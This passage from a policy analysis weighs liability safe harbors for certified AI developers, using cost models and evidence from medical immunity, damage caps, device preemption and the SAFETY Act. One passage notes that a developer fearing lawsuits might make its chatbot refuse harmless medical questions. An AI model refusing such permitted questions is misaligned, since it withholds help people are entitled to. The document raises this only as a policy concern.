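Between 0.2 and one third, the safe harbor makes accidents so much rarer that people as a group are better off, as its supporters hope, even though those who are still hurt recover nothing. From one third to two thirds, the developer would have taken certified care anyway, so the protection makes nobody safer and only moves money from injured people to the developer, apart from any saving in legal costs. Above two thirds, the committee's objection is correct, because the developer saves $2 million on care and accidents do $3 million more harm.

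Nobody knows which range real developers are in, because courts have decided so few AI cases, and *s* surely differs between kinds of harm. If a developer with $50 billion in assets caused a $1 trillion catastrophe, *s* would be no higher than 0.05, so the developer would not seek a certificate just for protection from catastrophe claims.

A bill can get around this by bundling catastrophic and ordinary risks. A developer might accept a standard that covers biological weapons in exchange for protection from ordinary injury claims, which is roughly what SB 813's first version offered. But developers value that protection most when *s* for ordinary claims is high, which is also when it reduces care the most. Such a bill could therefore lower the risk of catastrophe while making everyday injuries more likely.

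Shavell's combination would require certified care and leave liability in place. In the model, developers would then take certified care when *s* is below two thirds and higher care when it is above. This is at least as safe as the safe harbor at every value of *s*, and victims keep their claims. But the legislature must be willing to make certification compulsory. If it isn't, the safe harbor is a way to get developers to accept inspection.

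### The value of the product

So far the model has left out the system's benefits, which are central to the supporters' case. Suppose the system would earn its developer $4 million before the costs of care and accidents. If *s* is 0.8, the cheapest option without protection costs $4.8 million, so the developer won't release the system. With protection, the developer spends $2 million on certified care and releases it.

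Whether releasing the product is good overall depends on how much users gain. If they gain $10 million on top of the developer's $4 million, the total benefit of $14 million exceeds the $6 million cost of care and accidents. If they gain only $1 million, the total benefit is $5 million, and the protection has brought to market a product whose costs exceed its benefits. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that liability, especially strict liability, can discourage AI work whose benefits go mostly to other people. A legislature that relies on this argument should ask which useful products developers are holding back for fear of lawsuits.

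### Judging care under negligence

In the basic model, the developer pays the same share of the harm no matter how careful it was, which resembles strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care should owe nothing, so the result depends on what a jury would consider reasonable.

If juries expect higher care, a developer that takes it pays only the $4 million cost of that care. It will choose higher care once *s* is above one half rather than two thirds, so full protection will lower care over a wider range of *s*. If juries think certified care is enough, a certified developer already owes nothing, and the safe harbor only makes that result more certain. The deterrence objection is therefore strongest when a certificate requires less care than a jury would.

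### Outdated standards

The care a certificate requires may soon fall short of good practice. Suppose new capabilities raise the risk that remains under certified care from 4 percent to 7 percent, while higher care still leaves 1 percent. Without protection, a developer would take no care if *s* was below four ninths (about 0.44) and higher care if *s* was above that, so it would never stop at certified care.

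With protection, every developer with *s* above 0.2 takes certified care, even if the standard is outdated. Protection still lowers the risk from 10 percent to 7 percent when *s* is between 0.2 and 0.44, but above 0.44 it raises the risk from 1 percent to 7 percent. An outdated standard therefore makes protection harmful at lower values of *s* and raises the added harm from $3 million to $6 million.

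Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even a liability shield with conditions could "ossify" safety practices, at a time when researchers understand little about AI safety. Courts can ask what was reasonable when the developer acted, whatever the standard required, but protected developers would not have to answer that question. (Courts are slow too, since a final judgment can take years.)

Current standards are a weak basis for immunity. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark criticize the main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, because it requires companies to adopt policies, assess impacts and keep records but does not specify how to measure or reduce risks. A company could follow these procedures and still release a dangerous model.

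China has a more concrete standard. A tester samples questions from banks the developer compiled, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody knows how these requirements will affect the systems' quality. A numerical test is easier to enforce, but if passing it brings immunity, the developer has little reason to worry about questions the test leaves out.

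### Competition among certifiers

Suppose a second certifier offers a laxer certificate that costs the developer $1 million and leaves a 7 percent risk. With full protection, every developer that wants a certificate will choose the cheaper one, and the risk among those that would have used the stricter certifier rises from 4 percent to 7 percent. But the laxer certificate also attracts developers with *s* between 0.1 and 0.2, which would otherwise take no care, and makes them slightly safer.

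Liability would prevent the switch. Without protection, the lax option costs 1 + 7*s* and the strict option costs 2 + 4*s*, so the strict option is cheaper whenever *s* is above one third. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to hire a certifier that finds problems. Full protection removes that reason while creating the demand for certificates.

Hadfield and Clark recognized related dangers in an earlier paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A private regulator that sells its services to AI companies might help them cheat on the government's goals. Competition could also fail if one regulator became dominant, if several colluded, or if companies found it too expensive to switch. But having several regulators would give the government more than one source of information, and each regulator would have a reason to expose rivals that won clients by cheating.

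Easy switching between certifiers keeps prices down, but it also lets a developer leave a certifier that has just raised its standards. A bill could allow switching but require the old certifier to give the new one its file on the developer, including any unresolved problems.

Certifiers' independence may also be hard to preserve. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of a regulatory market, raises the possibility that AI companies would buy the startups created to regulate them. Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell any shares they own in AI companies, barring recent industry employees from certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry backgrounds. These rules would deal with personal conflicts of interest but not with a certifier's need for clients.

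### Reputation

Supporters can reply that developers have other reasons to be careful. Ball argues that developers will depend on their reputations to sell AI to large companies, especially in regulated industries, and that a certificate could matter more to them than an ordinary fine.

In the model, the risk of losing business after an accident could motivate a fully protected developer to take higher care, as liability otherwise would. Higher care costs $2 million more than certified care and reduces the chance of an accident by three percentage points, so the developer would choose higher care if an accident would cost it more than about $67 million in lost business.

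A smaller loss of business weakens the case for a safe harbor. Suppose an accident would cost the developer $30 million in business. That is too little to make a protected developer choose higher care. But an unprotected developer would add it to its expected liability and choose higher care once *s* was above about 0.37, instead of the two thirds required when reputation doesn't matter. Protection would therefore lower care in more cases than if reputation did not matter. Supporters who rely on reputation need to show that it is strong enough to make developers choose higher care without liability.

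The effect of a safe harbor on a developer's care probably varies by product. A bank choosing an AI supplier can ask about past accidents and take its business elsewhere, which gives the supplier a reason to be careful even with less liability. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving vehicle can't put that pressure on the developer because the pedestrian was never a customer.

### Risks that developers miss

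A developer may also underestimate its own risks, which favors the safe harbor. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the companies most eager to release models will be those that judge their models safest, however irrationally.

Suppose the developer believes that every risk in the original model is half its true size. Without protection, it takes no care unless *s* is above two thirds, and then it takes only certified care. With protection, it seeks a certificate once *s* is above 0.4. The safe harbor therefore raises care when *s* is between 0.4 and two thirds, and it never lowers care, because the threat of lawsuits was not leading this developer to exceed certified care.

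Shavell similarly extended his own model to cases where the regulator knows something about a danger that companies do not. Regulation then becomes more valuable if companies have underestimated the danger, and less valuable if they have overestimated it. This reasoning applies to AI only if the certifier can see what the developer has missed. A certifier that relies on the developer's own account may repeat the developer's mistakes.

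Protection could also make companies more willing to investigate risks, which Ramakrishnan worries liability discourages, because a protected developer has less to fear from its own test results. But it would have less reason to run the tests, since it wouldn't pay damages for a danger it failed to discover. The certifier would therefore have to require the investigation. A legislature could get some of the same benefit without a safe harbor by counting a company's efforts to investigate and record risks as evidence of reasonable care, as van der Merwe and colleagues suggest.

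### Partial protection

Halving a certified developer's liability works badly in the model because it eliminates higher care, just as full protection does. Certified care would cost 2 + 2*s* and higher care 4 + 0.5*s*, so higher care would be cheaper only if *s* were above four thirds, and *s* cannot exceed 1. Half protection also attracts slightly fewer developers than full protection, because a certificate is worth having only when *s* is above 0.25.

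The type of conduct that defeats the protection matters more than the percentage of liability removed. If plaintiffs can defeat the protection by proving ordinary negligence, and juries expect higher care, developers still choose higher care once *s* is above one half. But such weak protection gives them little reason to seek a certificate. Ball considers replacing his safe harbor with a rebuttable presumption covering all tort claims, and concedes that some developers would probably decline to take part.

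His preferred version withdraws protection for gross negligence, which would deter a developer from ignoring an obvious danger. But a developer that does no more than meet its certifier's standard is hardly grossly negligent, so the exception would not restore the incentive to take more care than the standard requires.

### How standards could keep rising

The supporters' best answer is a more demanding certificate. Suppose certifiers require higher care, so that a certificate costs $4 million and leaves a 1 percent risk. With full protection, a developer joins if *s* is above one half. If *s* is between one half and two thirds, the risk falls from 4 percent to 1 percent, and if *s* is above two thirds, it stays at 1 percent, so protection no longer lowers anyone's care.

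The drawback is that fewer developers participate. Those with *s* between 0.2 and one third would have accepted the cheaper certificate, but they refuse this one and take no care. Under a voluntary system, a certifier cannot demand more than the developer would otherwise expect to spend on care and liability. In the original model, that limit is $2.5 million when *s* is 0.25 and $4.8 million when *s* is 0.8. A legislature that believes lawsuits seriously threaten developers should insist on a demanding standard, because it can expect developers to accept it.

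Fathom says certifiers would have to update their standards regularly and predicts a "race to the top." Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* claims that competition would improve safety tests, many of which now use only a handful of prompts. This is plausible if certifiers compete to find dangers, but developers choose the certifier, and a fully protected developer gains little from a better test.

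Hadfield and Clark propose a more convincing mechanism. The government sets the outcomes certifiers must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and a certifier that misses them can lose its license. Certifiers then compete on cost and efficiency but not on how much safety they provide. The proposal also requires companies to buy a certifier's services, so a company can't avoid a rising standard by leaving the system.

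To enforce such targets, the government has to measure outcomes, which is feasible for common accidents but very hard for rare ones. Suppose each certifier in the model oversees five developers for three years, the length of a designation under SB 813, and that the accident risks are annual. A lax certifier, whose clients each have a 7 percent risk, has a 34 percent chance of seeing no accidents at all. A good one, whose clients each have a 4 percent risk, has a 46 percent chance of seeing at least one. A state that judged certifiers by accidents would therefore often punish good certifiers and miss lax ones.

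Licensing therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as near misses, user complaints and the government's own surprise tests. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials could attack a sample of certified systems to see whether a certifier's methods work. Ball proposes that lawmakers add numerical targets later, as data on incidents accumulate.

Revocation also has to be likely enough to worry developers. In the model, a lax certificate saves the developer $1 million. Suppose revocation would leave it liable for that year's accidents, at an expected cost of $7*s* million. With *s* at 0.8, the saving stops being worthwhile when the annual chance of revocation exceeds 18 percent. With *s* at 0.25, the chance must exceed 57 percent. The threat of revocation is therefore weakest for developers that already worry little about lawsuits.

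SB 813's first version let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation on useful grounds, including that new technology had made its methods obsolete. But the coalition pointed out that a certifier could break its plan and keep its designation unless it did so "systematically," and that the bill appeared to require the attorney general to designate at least one certifier even if no applicant was good enough. Committee staff doubted that the office could monitor certifiers continuously. A state would need its own technical experts and enough licensed certifiers that developers could use another if it closed one. Fortune (2026) published an argument that the federal FRONTIER Act would help create such a market by making independent verification a distinct field that attracts engineers.

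Continuous monitoring could cover the gap between annual audits. Ball expects certifiers to use AI agents to check compliance automatically. The certifier would need access to new model versions, incident reports and some usage data as they appeared, with safeguards for users' privacy. It would also need the power to order corrections that its published standard had not anticipated. Without that power, a developer could remain in full compliance and keep its liability protection even after the certifier noticed a new danger.

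## Checking the prediction against liability protections in other fields

If the model of developers' care is right, limiting liability should reduce care where lawsuits were a serious threat and have little effect where they were not. Courts and legislatures have limited liability for doctors, medical devices, drugs, antiterrorism products and companies that suffer data breaches. Economists have studied the medical protections closely, but the evidence from the other fields is thin and consists mostly of individual lawsuits.

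### Military patients who cannot sue

In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court barred service members from suing the federal government for injuries connected with their service. The rule covers malpractice by military doctors. Spouses, children and retirees treated in the same military hospitals can sue, and so can anyone the military health system sends to a civilian hospital.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate how the threat of lawsuits affects hospital care. They measured how the care of active-duty patients differed between military and civilian hospitals, then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in both. This accounts for differences in age and health between soldiers and their families, and for other differences between military and civilian hospitals, so what remains should be the effect of immunity.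 As a check, they looked at places where a base hospital closed and some service members had to use civilian hospitals instead.

The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Immunity reduced the resources used in a hospital stay by about 5 percent. After also adjusting for distance to the nearest hospital, Frakes and Gruber estimated a reduction of 0.049 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.007, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3.5 to 6 percent. Consistent with this, when a base hospital closed, treatment of nearby active-duty patients became 3 to 4 percent more intensive relative to other patients.

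Diagnostic testing fell much more, by 22 percent. Doctors who fear lawsuits may order tests that protect them in court but do nothing for the patient, which is called defensive medicine. Cutting only those tests saves money without harming patients, but patients suffer if doctors also skip useful ones. Frakes and Gruber therefore also looked at deaths, readmissions and safety incidents, and found no measurable harm.

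That result is reassuring but not conclusive. Only 0.47 percent of the patients in the sample died within 90 days, so a 5 percent increase in deaths would mean about two more per 10,000 admissions. Even a study of 2.4 million admissions could miss an increase that small.

Military doctors are also unlike AI developers in ways that probably weaken the effect of lawsuits. Most work for a salary, and when a dependent sues over care on a base, the federal government is the defendant and pays any damages. The patients who could not sue had other benefits, including up to $400,000 of life insurance that covered them automatically unless they declined it, as the Congressional Research Service (2019) explains. (Congress has since let service members file malpractice claims with the Defense Department, though they still can't sue.)

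Immunity does not always reduce treatment, either. In a second study by Frakes and Gruber, military immunity led to more cesarean births, with no detectable effect on the health of mothers or babies. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) cite the study in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a review of more than 100 pieces of evidence.

AI developers can act defensively too. A company worried about cases like that of the widow whose husband stopped taking his heart medicine might test its chatbot more thoroughly, or it might make the chatbot refuse harmless medical questions. A safe harbor could reduce both the extra testing and the needless refusals. Evaluations of a safe harbor should therefore count injuries as well as safety spending, because a fall in spending could mean less waste or less care.

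### Patient safety after damage caps

The best evidence that limiting liability makes people less careful comes from caps on noneconomic damages. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) studied five states that capped these damages in malpractice cases between 2003 and 2005: Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. They compared changes in patient safety there with changes in 26 states that did not adopt caps in that period.

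Zabinski and Black used patient safety indicators, which draw on hospital billing records to count injuries that good care can usually prevent. In an early draft, they found that these events rose by 10 to 15 percent after the caps, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom's 2015 review in Jotwell. Needleman (2022), in *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses*, gives 16 percent from a 2020 draft, along with a 31 percent fall in malpractice payments per physician. In the published article, Zabinski and Black conclude more cautiously that "certain non-fatal" events became more common, and they found no rise in deaths.

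The uncertainty is larger than the gap between the drafts suggests. Zabinski and Black acknowledge that because only five states adopted caps, all at about the same time, some other change in those states could have caused the increase. Ordinary statistical methods can also make results from so few states look more precise than they are, although the study used methods designed for that problem. In the study's favor, its results were similar across states and types of injury, and safety declined gradually, as one would expect if hospitals slowly spent less on preventing mistakes.

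Engstrom finds the result somewhat surprising, because malpractice law puts little pressure on individual doctors. Few patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims brings no payment. Insurance covers most of the payments that are made, and a doctor's premium usually does not depend on her own record. Doctors also have ethical reasons not to hurt patients.

Hospitals may explain part of the effect. Large hospitals often insure themselves, so they pay for claims directly and can decide how much to spend on safety across thousands of patients. In both respects, a big AI developer is much more like a hospital than a doctor.

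A cap is also a fairly mild protection, since it doesn't change the rules for proving negligence. If safety did fall when payments dropped by 31 percent, near-total immunity could do more damage, provided the developer would otherwise have expected to pay claims.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Many studies of malpractice law conflict with Zabinski and Black's findings. *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no evidence that caps made care worse. In a 2020 review that Needleman quotes, Michelle Mello and others concluded that most of the 37 studies they examined had not found a statistically significant link between greater liability risk and better care.

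Needleman, who argues for changing California's cap, objects that many of those studies were too small to detect changes in rare events. He reports that in all but one of the tort reform studies, the estimates were consistent with lower liability being associated with poorer care, even where the link was not statistically significant. His point is reasonable, but the estimates could share the same biases, so their agreement alone can't settle the question.

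Courtemanche and Garuccio view caps more favorably. For care other than childbirth, they find that studies most often detect no effect on quality, and they conclude that caps generally do not harm patients. They also warn that a study may detect no effect only because its estimate was too imprecise. A hospital association paid for their research. They count Zabinski and Black's study twice, once as evidence of no effect on deaths and once as evidence of an increase in nonfatal safety incidents, which is a fair reading.

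The evidence outside medicine is no clearer. Engstrom describes research on no-fault car insurance, which limits lawsuits between drivers. Some studies of New Zealand and Quebec found a marked increase in traffic deaths, while studies of American states found no effect. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, pointed out that limiting liability could save lives by lowering prices, which lets people buy more medicines and safety equipment. They found fewer accidental deaths in states that capped noneconomic damages. Van Rooij and Brownlee describe the evidence on deterrence as "inconclusive" in the full title of their survey, *Does Tort Deter?*

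Frakes and Jena studied changes in the legal standard of care itself and found signs that treatment improved when the law began to require better clinical practice. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement came in areas where care had been poor. Frakes and Jena did not find that care got worse when the law allowed a lower standard. The findings are encouraging for supporters of certification, since a demanding certificate might likewise help the weakest developers most. But the doctors in the study were still liable if they fell below the higher standard, so the results support raising the standard, not removing liability.

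### Safe harbors for doctors who follow guidelines

Medicine's closest equivalent to protection for a certified AI system is the guideline safe harbor, which protects a doctor who follows an approved clinical guideline. To estimate what such a law would have done in Oregon, Allen Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009 and judged how each would have ended with and without the protection. According to their abstract, reprinted in Allen (2014), *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, the law would have changed the result in the doctor's favor in only 1 percent of the claims.

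That is two or three cases. With a sample of that size, the true figure could be as high as about 3 percent, which would still be small. The estimate also depends on the reviewers' judgment, because Oregon did not have the law.

There are two likely reasons the effect was so small. Reviewers could find an applicable guideline in only half the cases, according to the medical blog KevinMD (2015). Where a guideline did apply, doctors who had followed it already had a good defense, and a safe harbor would not protect those who had ignored it.

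The safety benefit could be larger. According to KevinMD, the safe harbor could have prevented 15 percent of the bad outcomes in the study. But doctors would have to change their behavior, and protection that determines the outcome of one claim in a hundred gives them little reason to do so.

Experience in states that tried the idea supports that doubt. In the 1990s, Maine ran the best-known program. It let doctors in four specialties use approved guidelines as a defense, but they hardly ever did. According to a later article on malpractice reform, reprinted in Allen (2017), such programs had no apparent impact and "have withered."

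An AI safe harbor could cost injured people more than the Oregon proposal would have. In the Oregon study, a doctor was protected only if they had followed the guideline when treating the injured patient. Under Ohio's HB 628, a developer would keep its protection despite ordinary carelessness about the certified risk. The certificate covers the system as a whole, whereas the guideline covered the doctor's conduct in one case. A bill that protected developers only when they had met a standard specific to the failure would probably work like the Oregon proposal. Victims would lose little, and developers would have little reason to want it.

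### Approved medical devices

In 1996, a doctor opening Charles Riegel's blocked artery inflated a balloon catheter beyond the pressure its label allowed. The balloon burst, and Riegel needed life support and emergency surgery. He and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, over the catheter's design and label, among other things.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against the plaintiffs. A 1976 federal law prohibits states from subjecting medical devices to safety requirements that differ from federal ones. The court held that a jury verdict under state tort law is such a requirement, so federal law blocks (preempts) most claims about devices with premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke a federal rule and state law imposes the same duty.

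This strong protection follows a demanding review. The court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application, and that in 2005 it approved only 32 devices this way. It let another 3,148 onto the market after a much lighter review because they were similar enough to devices already on sale, and manufacturers can generally still be sued over those devices. A manufacturer also needs the FDA's permission before it changes an approved device in a way that affects safety, so it can't simply switch to a design a jury might prefer. An AI developer can usually update its model whenever it likes, and none of the certification bills requires anything close to 1,200 hours of review.

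The clearest effect of *Riegel* was on patients' claims. In 2007 Medtronic stopped selling Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires that connect a defibrillator to the heart, because some had fractured. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them. A federal judge dismissed the resulting lawsuits in 2009 because of *Riegel*. In 2010, while the plaintiffs' appeal was pending, Medtronic agreed to pay up to $268 million to settle roughly 8,000 claims, an average of about $33,000. Medtronic settled despite its strong protection, perhaps because the appeal still carried some risk, but nobody knows what the patients would have received without that protection.

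Evidence about safety is thin, and a good study would be hard to design. Most federal appeals courts that had considered the question had already ruled as the Supreme Court did in 2008, so comparing injuries before and after that decision would not isolate its effect. A researcher could compare approved devices with those that received the lighter review, but the approved ones are usually riskier and more complex. Injury reports are also an unreliable count of actual injuries, because doctors, patients and manufacturers decide whether to file them, and fewer lawsuits might mean fewer reports.

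### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

Michigan went further than other states in protecting drug companies. Under a 1995 law, an FDA-approved drug was not defective, and its manufacturer was not liable, if the drug and its label complied with the approval. The law made exceptions for companies that bribed officials or withheld information that would have kept the drug off the market.

The exception for withheld information was hard to use. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that federal law prevented patients from proving that a company had deceived the FDA unless the agency itself had found the deception. Another appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, which left the conflict unresolved. The same obstacle might not arise under a state AI bill, because its certifiers would not be federal agencies. But a federal bill, or a state bill that accepts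 federal testing in place of a certificate, should state expressly that an injured person can prove deception in her own lawsuit.

The immunity mattered most after Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 over an increased risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims across the country, but the Michigan law impeded claims by patients there. In 2011 a Michigan appeals court held that the immunity also barred the attorney general from recovering what the state's Medicaid program had spent on Vioxx. A safe harbor may therefore block suits by attorneys general unless the bill expressly preserves them.

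There is little reason to expect that the law made drugs more dangerous, and no good way to tell whether it did. Manufacturers sell the same drugs nationwide, and Michigan has about 3 percent of the US population, so a company that cut corners on safety would still have faced lawsuits in the other 49 states. Any decline in safety would also have harmed patients in every state, so comparing Michigan's patients with those elsewhere would not reveal it. The promised economic benefit is equally hard to find. Pfizer announced in 2007 that it would close its research campus in Ann Arbor, which employed about 2,000 people, although the immunity was still in force. But companies choose research sites for many reasons, so one closure is weak evidence.

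Michigan repealed the immunity in a law that took effect in February 2024. For the same reason, the repeal is more likely to affect Michigan patients' compensation than drug safety.

The same arithmetic applies to a state AI bill. Ohio has about 3.5 percent of the US population. If a developer expected to pay $250 million nationwide, as in the earlier illustration, immunity for claims from Ohio would save it less than $9 million. That gives the developer little reason to accept a demanding inspection or to become less careful. Injured people in Ohio, however, would lose as much as under a national law. California, with more than a tenth of the population, would have more influence, and several states acting together would have more still.

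### Liability and innovation

Supporters also argue that protection encourages useful inventions. Their best evidence comes from medical implants. Vitek, which made jaw implants containing Teflon, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of them failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won nearly all of those cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the sales. DuPont and other suppliers responded by refusing to sell materials to makers of permanent implants.

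In *How Does Product Liability Risk Affect Innovation?*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. They found that implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. In 1998 Congress limited the liability of suppliers that had only provided raw materials or parts.

This is a reasonable analogy for a developer whose general-purpose model becomes part of someone else's product. If lawsuits over a small company's medical app could ruin the developer of the underlying model, the developer might refuse to supply such companies. But Congress left the implant makers liable. The equivalent for AI would protect the model's developer if it supplied what it promised, and keep the app's developer liable for the finished product.

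Liability can also encourage invention. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals were associated with a fall of about 14 percent in medical device patents. Doctors who are less worried about lawsuits may have less interest in buying safer equipment. In 1993, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found from data on manufacturers that low or moderate liability costs went along with more product innovation, and only very high costs discouraged it. A safe harbor could therefore reduce demand for AI safety tools if developers no longer needed them to avoid damages, although a certifier could restore some of that demand by requiring them.

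### Antiterrorism technology

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress feared that companies would not sell security products if lawsuits over one attack could bankrupt them. The SAFETY Act of 2002 therefore gives two levels of protection to sellers of technology that the Department of Homeland Security has approved. The term "technology" includes services, such as guarding a stadium.

The first level, called designation, caps a seller's liability for an attack at the amount of liability insurance the department requires it to carry. In setting that amount, the department considers what insurers offer and whether the premiums would distort the product's price. If the department required $50 million of coverage and a failed scanner contributed to $400 million of injuries, victims could recover at most $50 million from the seller. The act also bars punitive damages and makes the seller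 responsible for only its own share of noneconomic damages.

The second level is certification, for which the department reviews whether the product is safe and works as intended. A certified seller gets a presumption that the government contractor defense applies. That defense normally protects companies that build equipment to the government's specifications, but under the act it also covers sales to private customers. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct in what it submitted to the department, so proof of careless design is not enough. The presumption is therefore close to immunity, as it is in Ohio's AI bill.

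The most important test came after October 1, 2017, when a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel fired on a music festival, killing 58 people that night and injuring hundreds. MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel and the festival grounds, had hired a security company, Contemporary Services Corporation, whose services were certified under the SAFETY Act. In July 2018 MGM sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing.

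MGM argued that the victims' claims arose from a failure of the certified security services and that the act allows such claims only against the seller, not its customers. The victims had a strong reply that the gunman had brought his weapons into the hotel, while the security company was working at the festival. Another strong reply was that the homeland security secretary had not made the declaration the act requires, that the shooting was an act of terrorism.

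MGM agreed to settle, so no court resolved these arguments, and the case does not show whether the act would have worked as Congress intended. Victims received $800 million, and insurers paid all but $49 million of it. Still, MGM's arguments show how broadly a customer may try to apply a supplier's certificate. Drafters of an AI bill that protects deployers should expect the same argument from a hospital or a fleet company, and should limit deployers' protection to failures in what the certifier examined.

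The department has approved hundreds of products and services, including the National Football League's stadium security practices, so the act attracts applicants. The number of approvals does not show how many applicants would have sold their products without the act. Nobody can measure the act's effect on safety either, because the protection matters only after a terrorist attack, and too few attacks have involved approved products to compare those products with unapproved ones.

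### Ohio's cybersecurity defense

Ohio also has a safe harbor for cybersecurity. Since November 2018, a company has been able to defend itself against a tort claim that its poor security caused a data breach by proving that it had and followed a written cybersecurity program. The program must reasonably conform to a recognized standard, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and suit the company's size and the sensitivity of its data. When the standard changes, the company has a year to update its program.

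This defense to negligence is much harder to establish than possession of a certificate. No certifier approves the program in advance, so the company has to prove in court that it conformed to the standard. A company whose written program required prompt software updates would struggle to use the defense if hackers exploited a flaw it had left unpatched for months. In most cases the evidence would be about the same as in an ordinary negligence suit. The defense also does not cover breach of contract.

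There is little evidence of uptake, because companies don't register to use the defense and many would follow the same standards anyway to satisfy customers, insurers or federal rules. Breaches are also hard to count. Companies generally have to notify the people affected but not the attorney general, and better security can increase the number of known breaches by detecting more of them. Other states have nevertheless copied the idea, which is evidence that it is politically attractive but not that it reduces breaches. Some of their laws offer weaker protection. Connecticut's 2021 law, for example, protects companies only from punitive damages.

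An AI bill could avoid this problem by requiring a public register of certified systems and standard reports of serious incidents from both certified and uncertified developers.

### How well the findings carry over to AI

| Protection | Comparison | What changed | Important difference from certified AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military immunity | Patients who could sue | About 5 percent less treatment; no measurable harm | The government pays when other patients sue |
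| Caps on noneconomic damages | States without new caps | 10 to 16 percent more safety events in drafts of one study; little or no effect in most others | Patients can still sue for negligence |
| Guideline safe harbor in Oregon | The same claims without the hypothetical law | A different result in 1 percent of claims | The doctor must have followed the guideline for that patient |
| Federal preemption for devices | No clean comparison | Patients lost many claims; effect on safety unknown | The FDA reviews each design and later safety changes |
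| Michigan's drug immunity | Other states, but only for compensation | Patients lost claims; effect on safety probably small | A federal agency had approved the drug |
| SAFETY Act | None | Hundreds of approvals; no ruling on the Las Vegas claims | It applies only after a terrorist attack |
| Ohio's cybersecurity defense | None | Uptake and effect on breaches unknown | The company must prove compliance in court |

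Liability protection reduced treatment in the military hospitals and may have reduced safety in the states with damages caps. Both results are possible because some of the care that lawsuits encourage is wasteful and some of it prevents injuries. A legislature cannot assume that AI developers under a safe harbor would cut only wasteful precautions.

The many studies that found no effect in medicine are weaker support for an AI safe harbor than they seem. If 2 percent of negligently injured patients sue and five sixths of valid claims succeed, patients receive compensation for fewer than 2 percent of those injuries, and insurance then shields the doctor. Such a small threat of liability should have little influence on care, so limiting it should change little. AI developers may face a similarly small threat when victims never discover that AI was involved. But when a death leads to a well-publicized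 lawsuit, a developer may expect to pay a large share of the damages itself, and the medical studies provide little evidence about that situation.

Scale is another reason for caution in applying evidence from medicine to AI. A doctor who skips a test endangers one patient, and thousands of doctors make that choice separately, so a small average effect in medicine is likely to remain small. A single decision about testing by an AI developer can affect every user of its model. The average effect of protection across developers might be close to zero even if one company's decision caused hundreds of injuries.

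The quality of the review matters as much as the strength of the lawsuits it replaces. Medical devices are the strongest precedent for giving up claims in return for inspection, but a public agency examines each device closely and controls later changes. The AI bills would give developers comparable protection when a private certifier approves their system, even though the system may change every few weeks.

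## Comparing certification that carries no liability protection

A legislature could also set up a certification system without changing injury law. The system would work only if developers were willing to pay for a certificate that did not protect them from lawsuits, or if the law required them to get one.

In the letter that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, the Consumer Attorneys of California argued that liability protection is unnecessary because courts can already credit a good certificate and disregard a poor one. On this view, a certificate from a more demanding certifier carries more weight in court. Automatic protection removes that difference by giving every valid certificate the same legal effect, however little the certifier checked.

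But the letter deals with what should happen after someone sues and does not explain why a developer would seek a certificate.

### What a certificate is worth as evidence

A certificate that serves only as evidence can still save a developer money. In the earlier illustration, a developer faced 50 death claims, each with a 30 percent chance of success and a $10 million payment. If a certificate persuaded enough jurors to lower that chance to 29 percent, it would reduce the developer's expected payments by $5 million. A certificate that cost $2 million would pay for itself if it lowered the chance by 0.4 percentage points.

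A startup that expects one such claim would need a reduction of 20 points, which is a large effect for a document that jurors are free to ignore. A certificate's value as evidence is therefore more likely to attract companies with huge numbers of users than small companies.

An audit can also hurt the developer that paid for it. If the auditor found a fault and the developer didn't fix it, an injured person's lawyer would want to tell the jury. Developers that expect bad results may avoid audits for this reason, even though they most need inspection.

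On the other hand, going without a certificate could become risky. If most medical chatbots had passed an audit, the widow whose husband stopped taking his heart medicine could use that custom as evidence against a developer that had skipped the audit. SB 813, as California enacted it, does not "establish liability solely for failure to comply with a standard," but the word "solely" seems to let jurors consider that failure along with other evidence. The California Chamber of Commerce raised this concern when it asked whether the bill's voluntary standards would become "de facto regulatory benchmarks." The pressure would take years to build because certification has to become common first.

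### The supporters' case for a legal reward

Supporters of certification doubt that developers will volunteer for it without something in return. When Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot program in 2026, Fathom described the legal benefit for verified companies as a "meaningful market incentive" to take part.

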